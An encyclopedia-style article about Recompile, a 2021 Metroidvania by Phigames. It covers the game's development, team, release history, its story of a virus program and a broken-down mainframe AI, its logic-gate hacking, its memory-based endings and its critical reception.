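# Recompile: the 2021 video game about a program becoming sentient

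## What Recompile is and how it was made

*Recompile* is an action-adventure video game that the small Manchester studio Phigames developed and Dear Villagers published in August 2021. The player controls The Program, a computer virus that someone named Janus has installed in an abandoned computer system called the Mainframe. The whole game takes place there, among ruins and towers that represent the system's parts. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Recompile review* describes the job as guiding The Program through the Mainframe, bringing its four sectors back to life, then installing The Program in the system. That involves a lot of jumping between platforms, shooting antivirus software and tampering with the circuits that control locked doors. At the end an artificial mind wakes up, the first of its kind in the game's world, and the makers say the player's behaviour decides what sort of mind it is.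 All of this takes one second in the outside world, since computers run so much faster than people.

### Terms

The makers call *Recompile* a Metroidvania, a word that combines the titles of two Japanese series from the 1980s, *Metroid* and *Castlevania*. In a Metroidvania, the player explores one large connected map and can reach some areas only after finding an ability elsewhere, such as a second jump in mid-air. Phi Dinh, the founder of Phigames and the game's programmer and designer, said in an interview on Game Rant that he likes these barriers because they stop players from straying too far. He also wanted the looser exploration of *Hollow Knight* and the *Zelda* games, which don't force the player down one route. The last ability in *Recompile* is flight, which lets The Program go anywhere.

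In the game, the Hypervisor is the artificial intelligence at the core of the Mainframe. Dinh introduced it just before release, in PlayStation Blog's *Bringing Recompile’s striking art style to life*, as the antagonist that tries to stop the player at every turn. Its name is borrowed from ordinary computing, where a hypervisor is software that lets one physical computer run several virtual machines. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and the hypervisor divides the processor and memory among them. The name makes some sense because a real hypervisor, though not intelligent, controls everything that runs on top of it.

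Sentience usually means the capacity to feel or experience things such as pain, while sapience means the capacity to reason and understand. A mouse is probably sentient but not very sapient, and a machine might conceivably be the other way round.

The game's publicity does not distinguish sentience from sapience. Dear Villagers' *Features a branching narrative world that reacts to the player’s choices* (2019), which announced the game, described The Program as "semi-sentient" code, while the game's Steam page calls it a "semi-sapient program". Dinh, announcing the PlayStation 5 version in 2020, called it a sentient virus that wants to achieve sapience and bring about the technological singularity (the point at which machine intelligence outgrows human control or prediction). Descriptions of the mind that the player helps to create vary too. A 2019 magazine preview called it the first "sentient"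 AI. Dinh called it the first "self-aware" AI in the 2020 announcement and the first "sapient" one in Push Square's *Exploring the PS5 Indie Action Game Recompile with Creator Phi Dinh*.

Only Dinh's 2020 version puts the words in an order, with The Program already able to feel but yet to learn to understand. If so, the preview must be wrong, since the first sentient AI would be the player's own character. It seems more likely that nobody at the studio or the publisher used the words strictly.

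### From TinyKeep to the Mainframe

*Recompile* was the second Phigames game, although Dear Villagers called it the studio's debut in another press release from 2019. The first was *TinyKeep* (2014), a fantasy game about escaping from a dungeon, with new rooms generated by the software each time. Dinh paid for it with £26,000 from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, £4,000 more than he had asked for. Shortly before the game came out, he told the local news site Mancunian Matters that he had spent all the money, as planned (*Manchester developer makes video game even HE can't beat*).

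Two features of *TinyKeep* look like early versions of what Dinh tried later. Just Adventure (2014) reported that the game had three endings, which depended on how the player played. Its monsters also fought each other, and in *Recompile* the player can set enemies on each other by hacking them. Dinh told Mancunian Matters that the monsters' AI was pretty simple and that the fun came from how the groups reacted to one another, with the player caught in the middle or leading them into traps.

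Dinh had studied computer science and later took a keen interest in AI and machine learning. As a child he watched *Tron* and the television series *ReBoot*, both about life inside a computer, and daydreamed about being trapped inside one. He told Game Rant that in 2014 he started prototyping a game set inside a computer. The first attempt was a turn-based strategy game that already had the gated progression. It failed because, in his words, "I'm bad at making puzzles and strategy design." The studio was good at action games, so he moved towards making one.

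On PlayStation Blog, Dinh listed three prototypes under the working title *Fort Mainframe*. The first was the strategy game, dated 2015. The second, from 2016, was an action platformer seen from above at an angle. In 2017 he made a simpler 3D platformer out of plain placeholder cubes, which he left rough on purpose so that future team members would want to fill in the gaps.

Sources give different dates for the start of the project. Film Stories' *Hack and slash*, a preview first published in the games magazine Wireframe in May 2019, puts it only three years earlier, in 2016. Dinh thought at the time that he had about a year of work left. The three-year figure may be measured from when the project became an action game, or it may be a loose estimate. For the first experiments, 2014 is probably the better date, since Dinh gave it himself and explained what he was making then.

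### The placeholder hero

The look of the main character turned the project into a job. Dinh and James Marshall, who did the visual effects and animation, had no character artist, so Marshall suggested filling any human figure with glowing particles until they had a proper design. They ended up with a system that assembles the hero from thousands of small cubes as it moves. Dinh posted it on Twitter in April 2018, people loved it, and the two decided they didn't need a character artist. The design also suited the story, because a virus has no body and a humanoid cloud of code that is neither male nor female is a reasonable way to depict one.

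It is a little unclear how far the post spread. In the 2019 press release, Dinh recalled that people shared it thousands of times within a day. Two years later, he told Game Rant it had 12,000 views, which would be oddly few for a post with thousands of shares. He took the prototype to publishers, and Dear Villagers signed it.

Until then everyone had worked unpaid. Marshall had a job at another company and worked on *Recompile* in his spare time because, he told Wireframe, he thought the game had so much potential. The publisher's money let Dinh go full-time in November 2018, and the others had joined him by the following May. Dinh also wanted a publisher to handle marketing and press, which he didn't want to do himself. The game took about four years of on-and-off experimentation, then nearly three years of paid work.

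### Who did what

Dear Villagers lists a team of four on the game's page:

- Phi Dinh led the team, wrote the code and designed the game.
- James Marshall made the animation and visual effects.
- Richard Evans did the sound design and music.
- Faye Simms handled the narrative and the puzzle design.

Simms, the narrative designer, is easy to overlook because Dinh, the programmer, named only himself, Marshall and Evans when he described the core team to Game Rant. Dinh also gave most of the interviews in which the studio explained the game's story, so the public account of what *Recompile* means is mostly his.

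The team was so small that they worked informally. Marshall would model something and send it over, and Dinh could have it in the game the same day. If it looked bad, they threw it out or reworked it. They spent about six months on damage alone, so that every enemy breaks into separate physical pieces and no two explosions look the same. Dinh told Game Rant that his studio cared more about how things feel than about balance and damage formulas, where other studios put their effort.

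The band 65daysofstatic, which had scored the space game *No Man's Sky*, joined the project through PhiOS, a framework Dinh had written for drawing text-only screens in the style of a 1980s command line. Dinh had released the code for anyone to use, and Paul Wolinski of the band emailed to ask permission to make music videos with it. Dinh saw the result and asked the band to build the interface of *Recompile*. About a year later, Evans was running short of time because he was also doing production and level design, so Dinh asked the band for a guest track. The band went on to work on the soundtrack and audio design too. Wolinski's biography on Audiokinetic's *Paul Wolinski* page says he became a UI programmer "accidentally".

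### Delay and release

Dear Villagers revealed the game on 4 March 2019 and planned a PC release for 2020. Two months later, Dinh's main worry was porting it to other platforms. The lighting and effects run in real time, and he expected them to run poorly on consoles and handhelds.

New hardware took care of some of that. Phigames built the game in Unity, a widely used game engine, and moved to its High Definition Render Pipeline, a set of tools for more realistic lighting on powerful machines. Dinh told Game Rant that this choice pushed the studio towards the new generation of consoles. He announced the PlayStation 5 version on 1 July 2020, a few months before the console went on sale, and Game Informer (2020) reported it the same day. An Xbox Series X version followed. GameSpot's *Recompile, A 3D Metroidvania With Hacking Mechanics, Is Coming To PS5* pointed out how rare it was for a small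 independent game to skip the PlayStation 4 and Xbox One. Dinh told Push Square that the move to PlayStation 5 was extremely smooth. The PC version can still run on older hardware, and Steam lists the GTX 750 Ti, a cheap graphics card from 2014, as the minimum.

Recompile missed its planned 2020 release. IndieDB's *Discover how Recompile makes the best of Unity's HDRP* still listed the game for release before the end of that year, but in the Push Square interview Dinh said only that the team was working its hardest and had no date to announce.

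*Recompile* came out on 19 August 2021 for PC, PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X and S. Dear Villagers priced it at €19.99 on PC and €24.99 on consoles. In Britain the Xbox version cost £20.99, according to Watton's release-day report for TheXboxHub, *Hack the Metroidvania Mainframe with Recompile on Xbox Series X|S, Game Pass*. The game was also on Game Pass, Microsoft's subscription library, from the first day. Microsoft removed it on 15 February 2023, according to GameSpot's *All The Xbox Game Pass Titles Leaving February 15*.

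### Since release

The game is still for sale. Xbox's *Recompile* store page lists it at the original £20.99, and subscribers now have to buy it before they can stream it. SteamDB's *Recompile* entry, which tracks the game's Steam listing, shows that the price fell by 90% to $1.99 during a sale in October 2025. The last change logged there was on 10 October 2025, but that could be the sale price or another store detail, so it isn't evidence of a patch. The Xbox store also marks the game as optimised for handhelds, which Dinh was worried about in 2019, though Phigames may not have had to change anything to get the label.

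Phigames does not seem to have released another game since *Recompile*. MobyGames' *Phigames* page, part of a database that volunteers maintain, credits the studio with *TinyKeep* and *Recompile* and nothing later. In 2022 the studio won funding for a third game from the UK Games Fund, which distributes government grants to young studios. Scottish Games Network's *Scottish Companies Claim Share of £8 Million in Round 9* (2022) reported that the fund chose 17 companies from more than 100 applicants in its ninth round, with up to £25,000 for each. UK Games Fund's *Round 9 Companies Announced* said the projects were due to finish within the year. UK Games Fund's *Phi Games* page describes the new game as a third-person action adventure about exploring hostile interplanetary systems, and in 2025 still listed it as an unannounced project.

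## The story in the logs and the rules of hacking

*Recompile* tells two stories at once, one inside the Mainframe and one outside it. Inside, the Program starts with almost no abilities and makes repairs on its way to the Hypervisor. Outside, the world is dying. Dinh told Game Rant that, amid a war and a climate disaster, a group of people is trying to hack a mysterious facility as humanity's last stand. Someone plugs a USB stick into a laptop and installs the virus, and one second later it has either worked or failed.

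The player never goes outside, but learns about it from short messages from Janus and from the memories, which are mostly logs of conversations between the Hypervisor and the people it used to work for. The player finds the memories out of order and often away from the main route. TrophiesHunter's *Recompile (EU)*, a guide written by players, counts 12 in the security region, 11 in data processing, 10 in communications and six in the opening areas. How many the player finds also affects the ending.

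### The Hypervisor and its scientists

The Hypervisor once helped run a base for six scientists. A player's review on Giant Bomb describes them as an advance team working out how to colonise space. The Game Hoard's *Recompile (Xbox Series X)* (2024) adds that they were testing systems for sustainable life on other planets. The Hypervisor logged every human who dealt with the Mainframe, according to Movies Games and Tech's *Review: Recompile* (2021), which is why the Program can find their conversations.

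At first the Hypervisor understood very little about people. Gaming Trend's *Recompile Review* describes an early log in which someone points at an object and asks the Hypervisor to define it, but the Hypervisor doesn't know to follow the line of the finger. Such things are hard to program in, so the scientists had to teach them to the Hypervisor by talking to it. Some of the memories may also be documentation, since a player on RAWG's *Recompile* page asked where to find the fourth log of "the ai user manual".

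Each system that the player repairs had a scientist attached to it, though the match can't be exact because there are six scientists and four systems. The Game Hoard reports that some of them gave the Hypervisor responsibilities that clearly strained it, while others tried to help it develop socially. Then trouble from outside closed in on the base, and the Hypervisor had to act in ways that nobody had designed it for. Its code kept changing to meet these demands, and it gradually acquired something like a personality. The trophies for finding every memory in a region are named Friend, Conspirator, Assistant, Colleague and Eulogist, which sound like roles that people played in the Hypervisor's life, or that it played in theirs.

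The Hypervisor also took up poetry. Slant Magazine's *In Recompile, a Fixer-Upper Computer Is Brought to Breathtaking Life* describes poetry and a sense of self as things the Hypervisor learned on its own, and finds the same artistic streak in the Mainframe's scenery. In January 2022, a player asked on RAWG whether anyone had archived all the poems outside the game.

The Hypervisor also taught itself self-deception, and then broke down. Slant Magazine's reviewer, Aaron Riccio, blames self-learning that nobody directed or checked. Nathan Birch, in Wccftech's *Recompile Review*, blames the scientists, who were lazy, careless and full of themselves rather than villainous. The two explanations are compatible, since careless people are likely to leave a learning system unchecked. They differ on whether a better team could have saved the Hypervisor. More conscientious scientists might have kept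 it sane if ordinary human failings did the damage, but would only have delayed the collapse if a system that rewrites itself tends to go wrong anyway. Birch seems to lean a little towards the second view, because he also takes the story to show how dangerous a sentient AI can be even in the "right hands".

Rock Paper Shotgun describes the humans as trapped in a claustrophobic dystopia and living under the AI's gaze. The Giant Bomb reviewer thought of *Wings of Honnêamise*, a 1987 Japanese animated film about a space programme that continues while a war builds around it.

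The Hypervisor is naive in the early logs, but by the time the Program arrives, it occasionally interrupts the player with what Gaming Trend calls "unhinged monologues". Whether it is sentient remains unclear. The Game Hoard's reviewer could not tell if its personality came from imitation, error or true sentience, but found the Hypervisor sympathetic regardless.

### What the Program is for

Accounts of the Program's mission differ. Before release, Film Stories described it as creating a sentient AI. Dinh wrote on PlayStation Blog that the end mission was "unclear" and would involve repairing some systems and dismantling others. TheXboxHub's *Recompile Review* describes the goal as taking down a rampant AI, while Slant Magazine says the player is trying to restore that same AI.

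How one describes the Program's job probably depends partly on how far into the story one looks. Dinh told Game Rant that the player starts out knowing only that the Program should do something to benefit Janus, its creator. The core sends security programs to stop it, so for several hours the Hypervisor looks like an enemy to destroy. But the player switches things back on in each region, and the Program merges with the core at the end, so "repair" describes the job better. The Game Hoard also rejects the reading of the Hypervisor as a rampant AI, because the Hypervisor never stages a takeover in the logs.

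Dinh didn't want to spoil why the group needs this particular facility. A likely reason is that Earth is dying and the scientists there were developing a biosphere to make other planets habitable.

### One second

Birch gives six or seven hours for finishing the game, plus two or three more for the best ending, and TrophiesHunter estimates seven to nine hours for all the trophies. If a middle figure of eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, had to fit into that one second, time inside the Mainframe would run about 28,800 times as fast as time outside.

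This isn't outlandish for a computer. The minimum processor that Steam lists for the game runs at 3 GHz, or three billion cycles a second, where a cycle is the basic step in a processor's work. Three billion cycles spread over 28,800 seconds gives about 100,000 cycles for each second of the Program's time.

Janus is harder to fit into the one-second timescale. The Game Hoard points out that Janus sends messages while the Program is working, and that these make it clear more than a second is passing. If a human takes a tenth of a second to press a key, that keystroke lasts 48 minutes for the Program. A message that took ten seconds to type would take 80 hours to arrive, long enough for the player to finish the game ten times. Janus might have written all the messages in advance and included them with the virus, but that doesn't explain the ones that suggest time is passing. The Game Hoard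 also notes that the one-second claim comes from the store page, not the game. It may be best to treat it as Dinh's premise, which the script didn't follow very strictly.

The ratio may explain why the people breaking into the Mainframe still use laptops and USB sticks, even though Dinh told Game Rant that it had been abandoned for thousands of years. This is only a guess, but if he meant years as the programs inside experience them, a thousand years would take less than 13 days outside, and the accident that left the Mainframe in ruins would be very recent.

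### Five regions and five solids

The game opens in a tutorial area called Install, which leads to a hub called the Central Exchange. Portals there lead to four systems: security (red), data processing (green), communications (yellow) and the biosphere (blue). Players can enter most of them early, but there is an intended order. The Giant Bomb reviewer got to the far end of data processing before finding a gap that needed an upgrade from security, then had to walk back.

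Dinh built this world on what he calls a theme of five, taken from the Platonic solids. These solids, which include the cube, are the only five convex solids whose faces are all the same regular polygon, with the same number of faces meeting at every corner. Plato matched four of them to fire, earth, air and water, and the 12-faced dodecahedron to the universe as a whole. Later writers linked the dodecahedron with ether, which represents energy in the game.

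| Biome | Solid | Element | System | Trait Dinh gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TET | Tetrahedron | Fire | Security | Has outgrown its programming and wants to take over the rest |
| HEX | Cube (hexahedron) | Earth | Data processing | Programming and authoritarian order |
| OKT | Octahedron | Air | Communications, or mission control | Mathematical functions and chaos theory |
| ICO | Icosahedron | Water | Biosphere | A special function he kept secret |
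| USER | Dodecahedron | Ether | Install and the Central Exchange | None given |

Parts of the table are inferred. Dinh spelled out the pairing only for fire and water, so the pairings for earth and air follow Plato's scheme, and the dodecahedron is matched with USER by elimination.

The enemies also take their shapes from the solids. The boss of the HEX region is a kind of Rubik's Cube made of ordinary cube enemies stacked up, and The Game Hoard describes another boss as a pyramid of smaller robots that shoots flames from its many eyes.

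Dinh also said that the regions are in conflict with one another. Like the Hypervisor, the security system started as a tool with a fixed job and grew past it, though on a smaller scale. The Hypervisor eventually turned to poetry, but the security system seems to want only more territory.

### How hacking works

Dinh finds hacking silly in most games, where the player walks up to a keypad and completes a mini-game to open the door. He told Game Rant that thieves in a heist film would look for whatever powers the cameras and laser tripwires and cut it off. He wanted *Recompile* to work that way, so that players get an effect by changing its cause. His inspirations included *SpaceChem* and *Infinifactory*, puzzle games in which players build machines out of simple parts, although his version is much simpler.

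Pipes in the Mainframe work as electrical wires. When the player presses a button, a glowing current travels along the pipe to a door, a lift or a machine that produces enemies. On the way it may pass through a logic gate. An AND gate passes power along only if all its inputs are on, an OR gate needs at least one input on, and a NOT gate reverses its input.

The player gradually unlocks the tools for changing these circuits, starting with the Recompile ability, which freezes the screen and lets the player move a cursor around. NME's *‘Recompile’ review* complains that the game introduces this as a way to hack nodes and enemies, although both functions require further upgrades. Until then, the player can use it to view the map and examine objects to learn what they do.

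In an invented example, switches A and B both feed an AND gate, which feeds a door. The player has turned A on but can't reach B. With only one input on, the gate sends no power and the door stays shut. The player freezes the screen, selects the gate and pays to invert it. An inverted gate gives the opposite of its usual output, so the door opens with B still off.

| Switch A | Switch B | Door with the normal AND gate | Door with the inverted gate |
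|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Shut | Open |
| On | Off | Shut | Open |
| Off | On | Shut | Open |
| On | On | Open | Shut |

The last row shows that the door closes again if the player later finds switch B and turns it on. The player then has to turn a switch off or change the gate back. Inverting the right gate should also cut the power to a machine that produces enemies.

Phigames seems to have reduced the system before release. In a 2020 announcement, Phi Dinh promised that players could override, invert or completely disable the gates. The game's Dear Villagers page contains two descriptions. The older one lists the same three options and describes circuits that power "every single environmental feature". The newer one lists only inverting gates and changing them back, and has "many" in place of "every single".

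Hacking also costs bits, a currency the player earns by destroying enemies. TheXboxHub's reviewer found that dead enemies don't come back, so a player who runs out of bits in the middle of a puzzle has to search the world for something to kill and then walk back. Gaming Trend reports endless enemies, but only during certain puzzles, until the player solves them. Dear Villagers advertises hacking as a way past obstacles "peacefully and safely", but the player has to shoot enemies to pay for it.

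The game doesn't have much hacking. The Giant Bomb reviewer says the logic puzzles stop completely after the first two regions, and that players solve many of them by trial and error.

### Rewriting the inhabitants

Enemies work on the same principle as doors. Each one has a target, finds a way to it and attacks. Dinh told Game Rant that enemies have no instruction to kill the player, who is "just a target, like anything else in the game". Hacking an enemy gives it a different target. The player can set two enemies shooting at each other and run away or, according to Rock Paper Shotgun, make one fry itself. The AI Overwrite upgrade temporarily turns enemies into allies.

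Few players may have used it much. It comes late, as a reward for clearing a region, and by then the NME reviewer had stopped thinking of hacking as an option. About 3% of the players RAWG counted had earned the achievement for hacking 16 enemies.

The older Dear Villagers text calls the inhabitants "half-sentient, half-deterministic subroutines", a race that grew out of neglected code after the fall of something called the Seven Suns. Enemy hacking can therefore be read as spending a few bits to replace a half-sentient being's goal, after which it pursues the new goal as readily as the old one. The Program that does this is supposedly becoming sentient itself, and it got its own goal from Janus in much the same way. This reading is not Dinh's own explanation, but it fits awkwardly with the publisher's advice to "observe and respect all perspectives", since hacking lets the player delete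 them.

This reading has limits. The line about half-sentient subroutines is missing from the newer description, and reviewers mostly describe the enemies as drones or antivirus software. If the enemies feel nothing, giving one a new target does it no harm. The Game Hoard doubts that even the Program develops a mind, because it stays faceless throughout. The Hypervisor is a stronger case. The scientists changed it too, though more slowly and mostly without meaning to, and the logs show how those changes affected it.

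## How the player's conduct leads to an ending

Dinh wanted *Recompile* to include several possible futures for artificial intelligence, some of them good. He told Game Rant that he had looked at how films, books and television programmes imagine an AI becoming sentient. The obvious outcome was the one in *The Terminator*, where the machines exterminate humanity. He also liked Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, about a rich civilisation in space that people share with vastly intelligent machines. Game Rant's feature *Recompile Combines Metroidvania, Zelda, The Matrix, and Sci-Fi* contrasts Banks's AIs and humanoids, who colonise space together and form a special bond, with the AI in *The Terminator*, which hunts people down.

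Dinh called the relationship between humans and machines in the Culture symbiotic, which is a bit generous, since Banks's machines run nearly everything and could manage without the humans. But the Hypervisor's scientists were also preparing to colonise space, so a similar partnership would fit easily into the game's story.

### What Dinh promised before release

The new mind was originally meant to take after the player. Dinh said in the 2019 preview on Film Stories that players who went around shooting things would end up with an angry AI, and that stealthy players who preferred hacking would get a different personality, which he didn't describe. According to the preview, the world would also change depending on the player's approach.

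Brown reported in the PC Gamer article *Recompile shows off its flashy hacking powers in a slick new trailer* that the story would also depend on "more overt choices". Calming an enemy by hacking it instead of hitting it could have consequences later.

When Phi Dinh announced the PlayStation 5 version in 2020, he said that an aggressive player with destructive weapons would create a "similarly violent antagonist", and he left readers to imagine what that would mean for humanity. The result would also depend on how the player resolved "certain narrative situations". He hoped people would finish the game several times to see which AIs they got.

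It isn't always clear which AI the promise was about. Dinh was talking about the mind that the player creates. According to a caption in the 2019 preview, the AI reacts more aggressively to a player who goes in shooting, which sounds more like the Hypervisor fighting back. A game could do either without the other. Harder fights would affect the player immediately, whereas the new mind's character would show only at the end.

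In the older description on its page for the game, Dear Villagers says *Recompile* is meant to be the first Metroidvania with "multiple, highly dynamic critical paths". A critical path is the series of steps a player must take to finish a game, so this means different routes through the middle of the story as well as different endings. Dear Villagers also says that play style and choices will give each player a unique story, and that players must decide whether to help or hinder the Mainframe's inhabitants. It seems to have scaled this promise back later.

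The newer description has none of this. It offers multiple endings based on the player's actions, such as repairing systems, restoring lost data and hacking or destroying enemies. It replaces "dynamic branching narrative system" with "non-linear exploration", which only means that players can visit places in different orders. Steam carries the newer text, but other sites still carry the earlier claims. PlayStation's page refers to "dynamic outcomes based on play style", and RAWG lists multiple endings that depend on play style.

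### How the memories are supposed to decide it

By release, Dinh was describing a more specific rule. He told Game Rant that the game counts the memories a player has collected from each biome and combines those counts at the end to select one of five endings. He still saw this as a reward for play style, because the mechanics a player uses most open up different areas, which contain different memories. Under this rule, the game can select an ending without measuring aggression.

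The rule suits the story quite well. The Hypervisor became what it was by talking to people, and the Program reads those conversations before it merges with the core. What the Program has learned could plausibly influence what it becomes, perhaps more than the number of robots it has shot.

Play style only matters, though, if fighters and hackers end up with different memories. The layout of the Mainframe helps a little. TheSixthAxis' *Recompile Review* found that the upgrades for movement, combat and hacking are each almost entirely in their own biome. Birch's Wccftech review places almost all the weapon upgrades in TET, the security region. Someone who enjoys shooting therefore has a reason to search TET early and thoroughly, and will probably collect more of its memories.

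But every player has to repair all four systems, so players can't skip a region that doesn't suit them, only search it less carefully. According to TrophiesHunter's *How to unlock the Eulogist achievement in Recompile*, players need both the double jump from the green region and the dash from the red one to collect the last three memories in the Central Exchange. A peaceful explorer who wants every memory must therefore still go through the security region.

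Players also have little reason to specialise. Rock Paper Shotgun found it easier to blast a robot with a shotgun than to rewire it, and Xbox Tavern's *Recompile Review* calls the hacking upgrades underused outside one biome. Most players probably shoot whatever gets in their way and hack only when they have to, in which case they would differ mainly in how much they explore.

The guide gives memory counts for four of the five biomes:

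| Biome | Memories | Achievement for finding them all | Share of players who earned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TET (security) | 12 | Friend | |
| HEX (data processing) | 11 | Conspirator | 5.94% (RAWG) |
| OKT (mission control) | 10 | Assistant | 5.94% (RAWG) |
| ICO (biosphere) | | Colleague | |
| USER (Install and the Central Exchange) | 6 | Eulogist | 10.2% (TrophiesHunter, PS5) |

Dinh never gave the formula, which would matter a lot with such uneven numbers. If the ending went to the biome with the most memories, the result could depend on how they were counted. In an invented example, a player has no memories from ICO, eight from TET, six from HEX, four from OKT and five from USER. TET wins by raw count, but USER wins by share of available memories, because the player has five of its six (83%) and only eight of TET's 12 (67%).

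Neither version works well for a player who finds everything. Raw counts would always give that player the same ending, the one for the biome with the most memories. Shares would produce a five-way tie at 100%, so the game would need another rule, such as a special ending for completing the collection.

### The five endings

TrophiesHunter's guide lists six achievements at the last boss. Arachnocide, which means killing spiders, is presumably for winning the fight. The other five are Singularity, Scorched Earth, Theocratic, Solipsist and Ecocentric. Dinh said that the game has five endings, so these are very likely their names, although the guide doesn't label them that way. Singularity is the least certain, because the mission's purpose is to bring about a singularity and the achievement could be for finishing the game with any ending.

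Reviewers avoided spoiling the endings, so the names are the best clue to what happens to the Program, the Hypervisor and humanity.

| Achievement | What the word usually means | Biome it might belong to |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Machine intelligence outgrows human control or prediction | USER |
| Scorched Earth | Destroying everything that an enemy could use | TET |
| Theocratic | Ruled by priests, or in the name of a god | HEX |
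| Solipsist | Someone who thinks only their own mind is certain to exist | OKT |
| Ecocentric | Valuing whole ecosystems instead of putting humans first | ICO |

The last column is guesswork, based on Dinh's theme of five. Ecocentric fits the biosphere, and Scorched Earth fits a region full of fire and weapons. Dinh associated HEX with authoritarian order, which is at least close to theocracy. Solipsist and Singularity go with the two remaining biomes by elimination, and Solipsist is an odd match for mission control unless the writers meant it as a joke.

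Scorched Earth is the only ending whose name sounds much like *The Terminator*, and none of the names clearly refers to the Culture. An ecocentric AI might look after the planet and still decide that the planet would be better off with fewer people. Singularity is the most likely to be the partnership that Dinh admired, since he wrote in 2020 that humankind depended on the virus bringing about a singularity.

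### A sum or a choice

Birch found the game less reactive than its developers had promised, with endings that mostly depend on the percentage of collectibles found. He says players who want the best ending can expect to spend longer in the Mainframe.

Similarly, Xbox Tavern's reviewer finished the game once, spent half an hour collecting the logs they had missed, and then got what they call the "true" ending. They describe the difference between the two outcomes as "stark". This is fairly good evidence against the original promise, because the ending changed even though the reviewer had shot enemies on the way to the first one and didn't start again with a gentler character. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer also says that the result of the installation depends on how much the player learns along the way.

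In Dinh's description, the biome that memories come from affects the ending, so two players with 20 memories each could get different endings. The other accounts fit a simpler scale, with a poor ending for players who find few memories and a better one for those who find them all. Neither Birch nor Xbox Tavern's reviewer mentions the balance between biomes, though someone trying to collect everything might not have noticed it.

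The completion guide suggests that the ending doesn't depend only on the sum of the memories collected. It lists timestamps for a video in which the player collects the memories one biome at a time, finishing with USER, before reaching the last boss and all five likely endings. Players can't put memories back, so if the ending were purely a sum, a player with a full set would get the same result every time, and the video would show only one ending at that point.

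The simplest explanation is that the player makes a choice during the finale and can replay it to choose differently. A review reposted on a forum, apparently IGN's, gives some support to this. It says that players need the text logs to complete the final boss encounter, but withholds the reason to avoid spoilers. The memories must therefore affect the encounter itself, as well as counting towards a total that the game checks afterwards. They might unlock options, with a full set making all five available.

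The person who made the video may also have kept old save files with fewer memories, or edited in footage from other playthroughs, and grouped the endings together for convenience. The list doesn't rule this out. Still, it seems most likely that the memories determine which endings are open and the player then picks one. This would also explain why Birch wrote that the endings are "mostly" based on the percentage.

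If that is right, a player could shoot everything in the Mainframe, read all the logs and then choose Ecocentric. A player who spared as many enemies as possible but ignored the logs might not have the option.

Gfinity Esports' *Recompile Review - Infinite Options In A Striking World* disagrees, saying that everything in the game reacts to the player. Its reviewer mentions multiple endings, many ways to influence the world for better or worse, and a narrator who responds to what the player does, as in *Bastion* (2011). But one of the examples, scenery that turns into platforms as the player gets close, happens however the player behaves, and a narrator can comment on an action that changes nothing later. The review shows that the game can feel responsive, which is compatible with Birch's finding that the player's conduct mostly doesn't affect the outcome.

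### What the achievements record

The game tracks whether the player kills enemies in at least two places. RAWG lists an achievement called Vaporware for completing TET Access Control without killing any enemies, and another called Spyware for doing the same in TET Shield. Both are in the security region, where a peaceful approach is presumably hardest. Phigames could therefore have made the ending depend on whether the player avoids killing, but none of the accounts of the endings mentions such a link, and the known reward is the achievement.

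On RAWG, 4.95% of players had earned each of these, close to the 5.94% who had found every memory in HEX and the same share who had done so in OKT. The site gives neither the platform nor the number of players, but these percentages match five and six players out of 101, and the 2.97% who had hacked 16 enemies matches three out of 101. No smaller group would produce all of these figures, although a multiple of 101 would. If the group was that small, one more person finding all the OKT memories would have raised that figure by about one percentage point.

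TrophiesHunter's 10.2% figure for Eulogist is for the PlayStation 5 version, and the site also doesn't give the number of players. The figure looks much higher than RAWG's, but USER has only six memories, so it takes less time than clearing HEX or OKT. Three of the six are in Install, the tutorial area. A player commenting on the guide couldn't find a way back there, but later worked out that a portal to it opens after all the levels are complete. Anyone who misses a memory in the first few minutes may therefore have to wait until nearly the end of the game to collect it.

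All these rates also include people who gave up early. RAWG lists an average playtime of two hours, about a third of the time Birch gives for finishing the game, so many of the players it counted probably never saw an ending.

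## What critics and players reported

Critics mostly liked *Recompile*'s story and look but found it a chore to play. OpenCritic, which averages professional reviews, labels the game "Weak". Metacritic, another review aggregator, had a higher score at launch, according to ResetEra's *Recompile review thread*, a forum discussion that collected the first scores. Player ratings were lukewarm on Steam and much higher on PlayStation Store, but few players rated the game on either.

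| Site | Who rated it | Result | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCritic | Critics | Average of 64 out of 100; 19% recommend it | September 2026 |
| Metacritic (PC version) | Critics | 71 out of 100 | August 2021 |
| Steam | Players | "Mixed", from 135 reviews | September 2025 |
| PlayStation Store | Players | 4.21 out of 5, from 34 ratings | July 2026 |

Timing probably explains part of the gap between 64 and 71. OpenCritic's *Recompile Reviews* pages list 26 scored reviews. On a 100-point scale, the 13 published by 20 August 2021 average 67, and the 13 published later average 60. The 19% figure matches five of 27 reviews, most likely the four with scores of 8/10 or higher and Rock Paper Shotgun's unscored review. About three-quarters of the games on OpenCritic rank above *Recompile*.

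Steam uses "Mixed" when 40% to 69% of reviews are positive, so between 54 and 94 of those 135 players recommended the game. The PlayStation average comes from so few ratings that five more one-star ratings would lower it to about 3.8. The average isn't good evidence that the PlayStation version is better, since the NME and Wccftech reviewers both played on PlayStation 5 and were disappointed.

### Getting lost and falling off

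IGN's reviewer, Travis Northup, gave the game 6/10. In his one-line verdict on OpenCritic, he praised its "great story" but called the platforming, puzzles and combat forgettable. Birch at Wccftech (5.5/10) and the reviewers for NME and TheSixthAxis (6/10) also liked the story and the visuals, but their criticisms were harsher than Northup's.

Much of the criticism is about not knowing where to go. Birch often got stuck and couldn't tell whether he needed a new ability or had missed the solution. NME's reviewer found the map useless and resented walking back through huge areas with no fast travel. TheSixthAxis' reviewer once finished an objective without realising it and wandered for 15 minutes. The message confirming it appeared only after the Program fell to its death and respawned.

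Reviewers disagree about where a new player should start. Birch recommends TET, the security region, because its weapons and dodge make the fighting bearable. TheSixthAxis' reviewer did start there, without the double jump or the dash, and found it more frustrating than it needed to be. A player on ResetEra had better luck, finding the upgrades in what seemed to be the intended order and getting AI Overwrite and a powerful rifle before the halfway point. Slant Magazine's reviewer got both too late to make much use of them. Experiences will always differ somewhat in a game that lets people choose their own route, but in Recompile, whether players enjoy themselves seems to depend on the route they take.

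The other big complaint is about the platforms. TheSixthAxis' reviewer compares many of them to broken glass, and says they are tilted so that the Program slides off and that some have holes in the middle. NME's reviewer kept slipping through cracks that were too dark to see, and in some areas fell for over ten seconds. Birch describes the same long falls, and also blames the camera and the floaty jumps.

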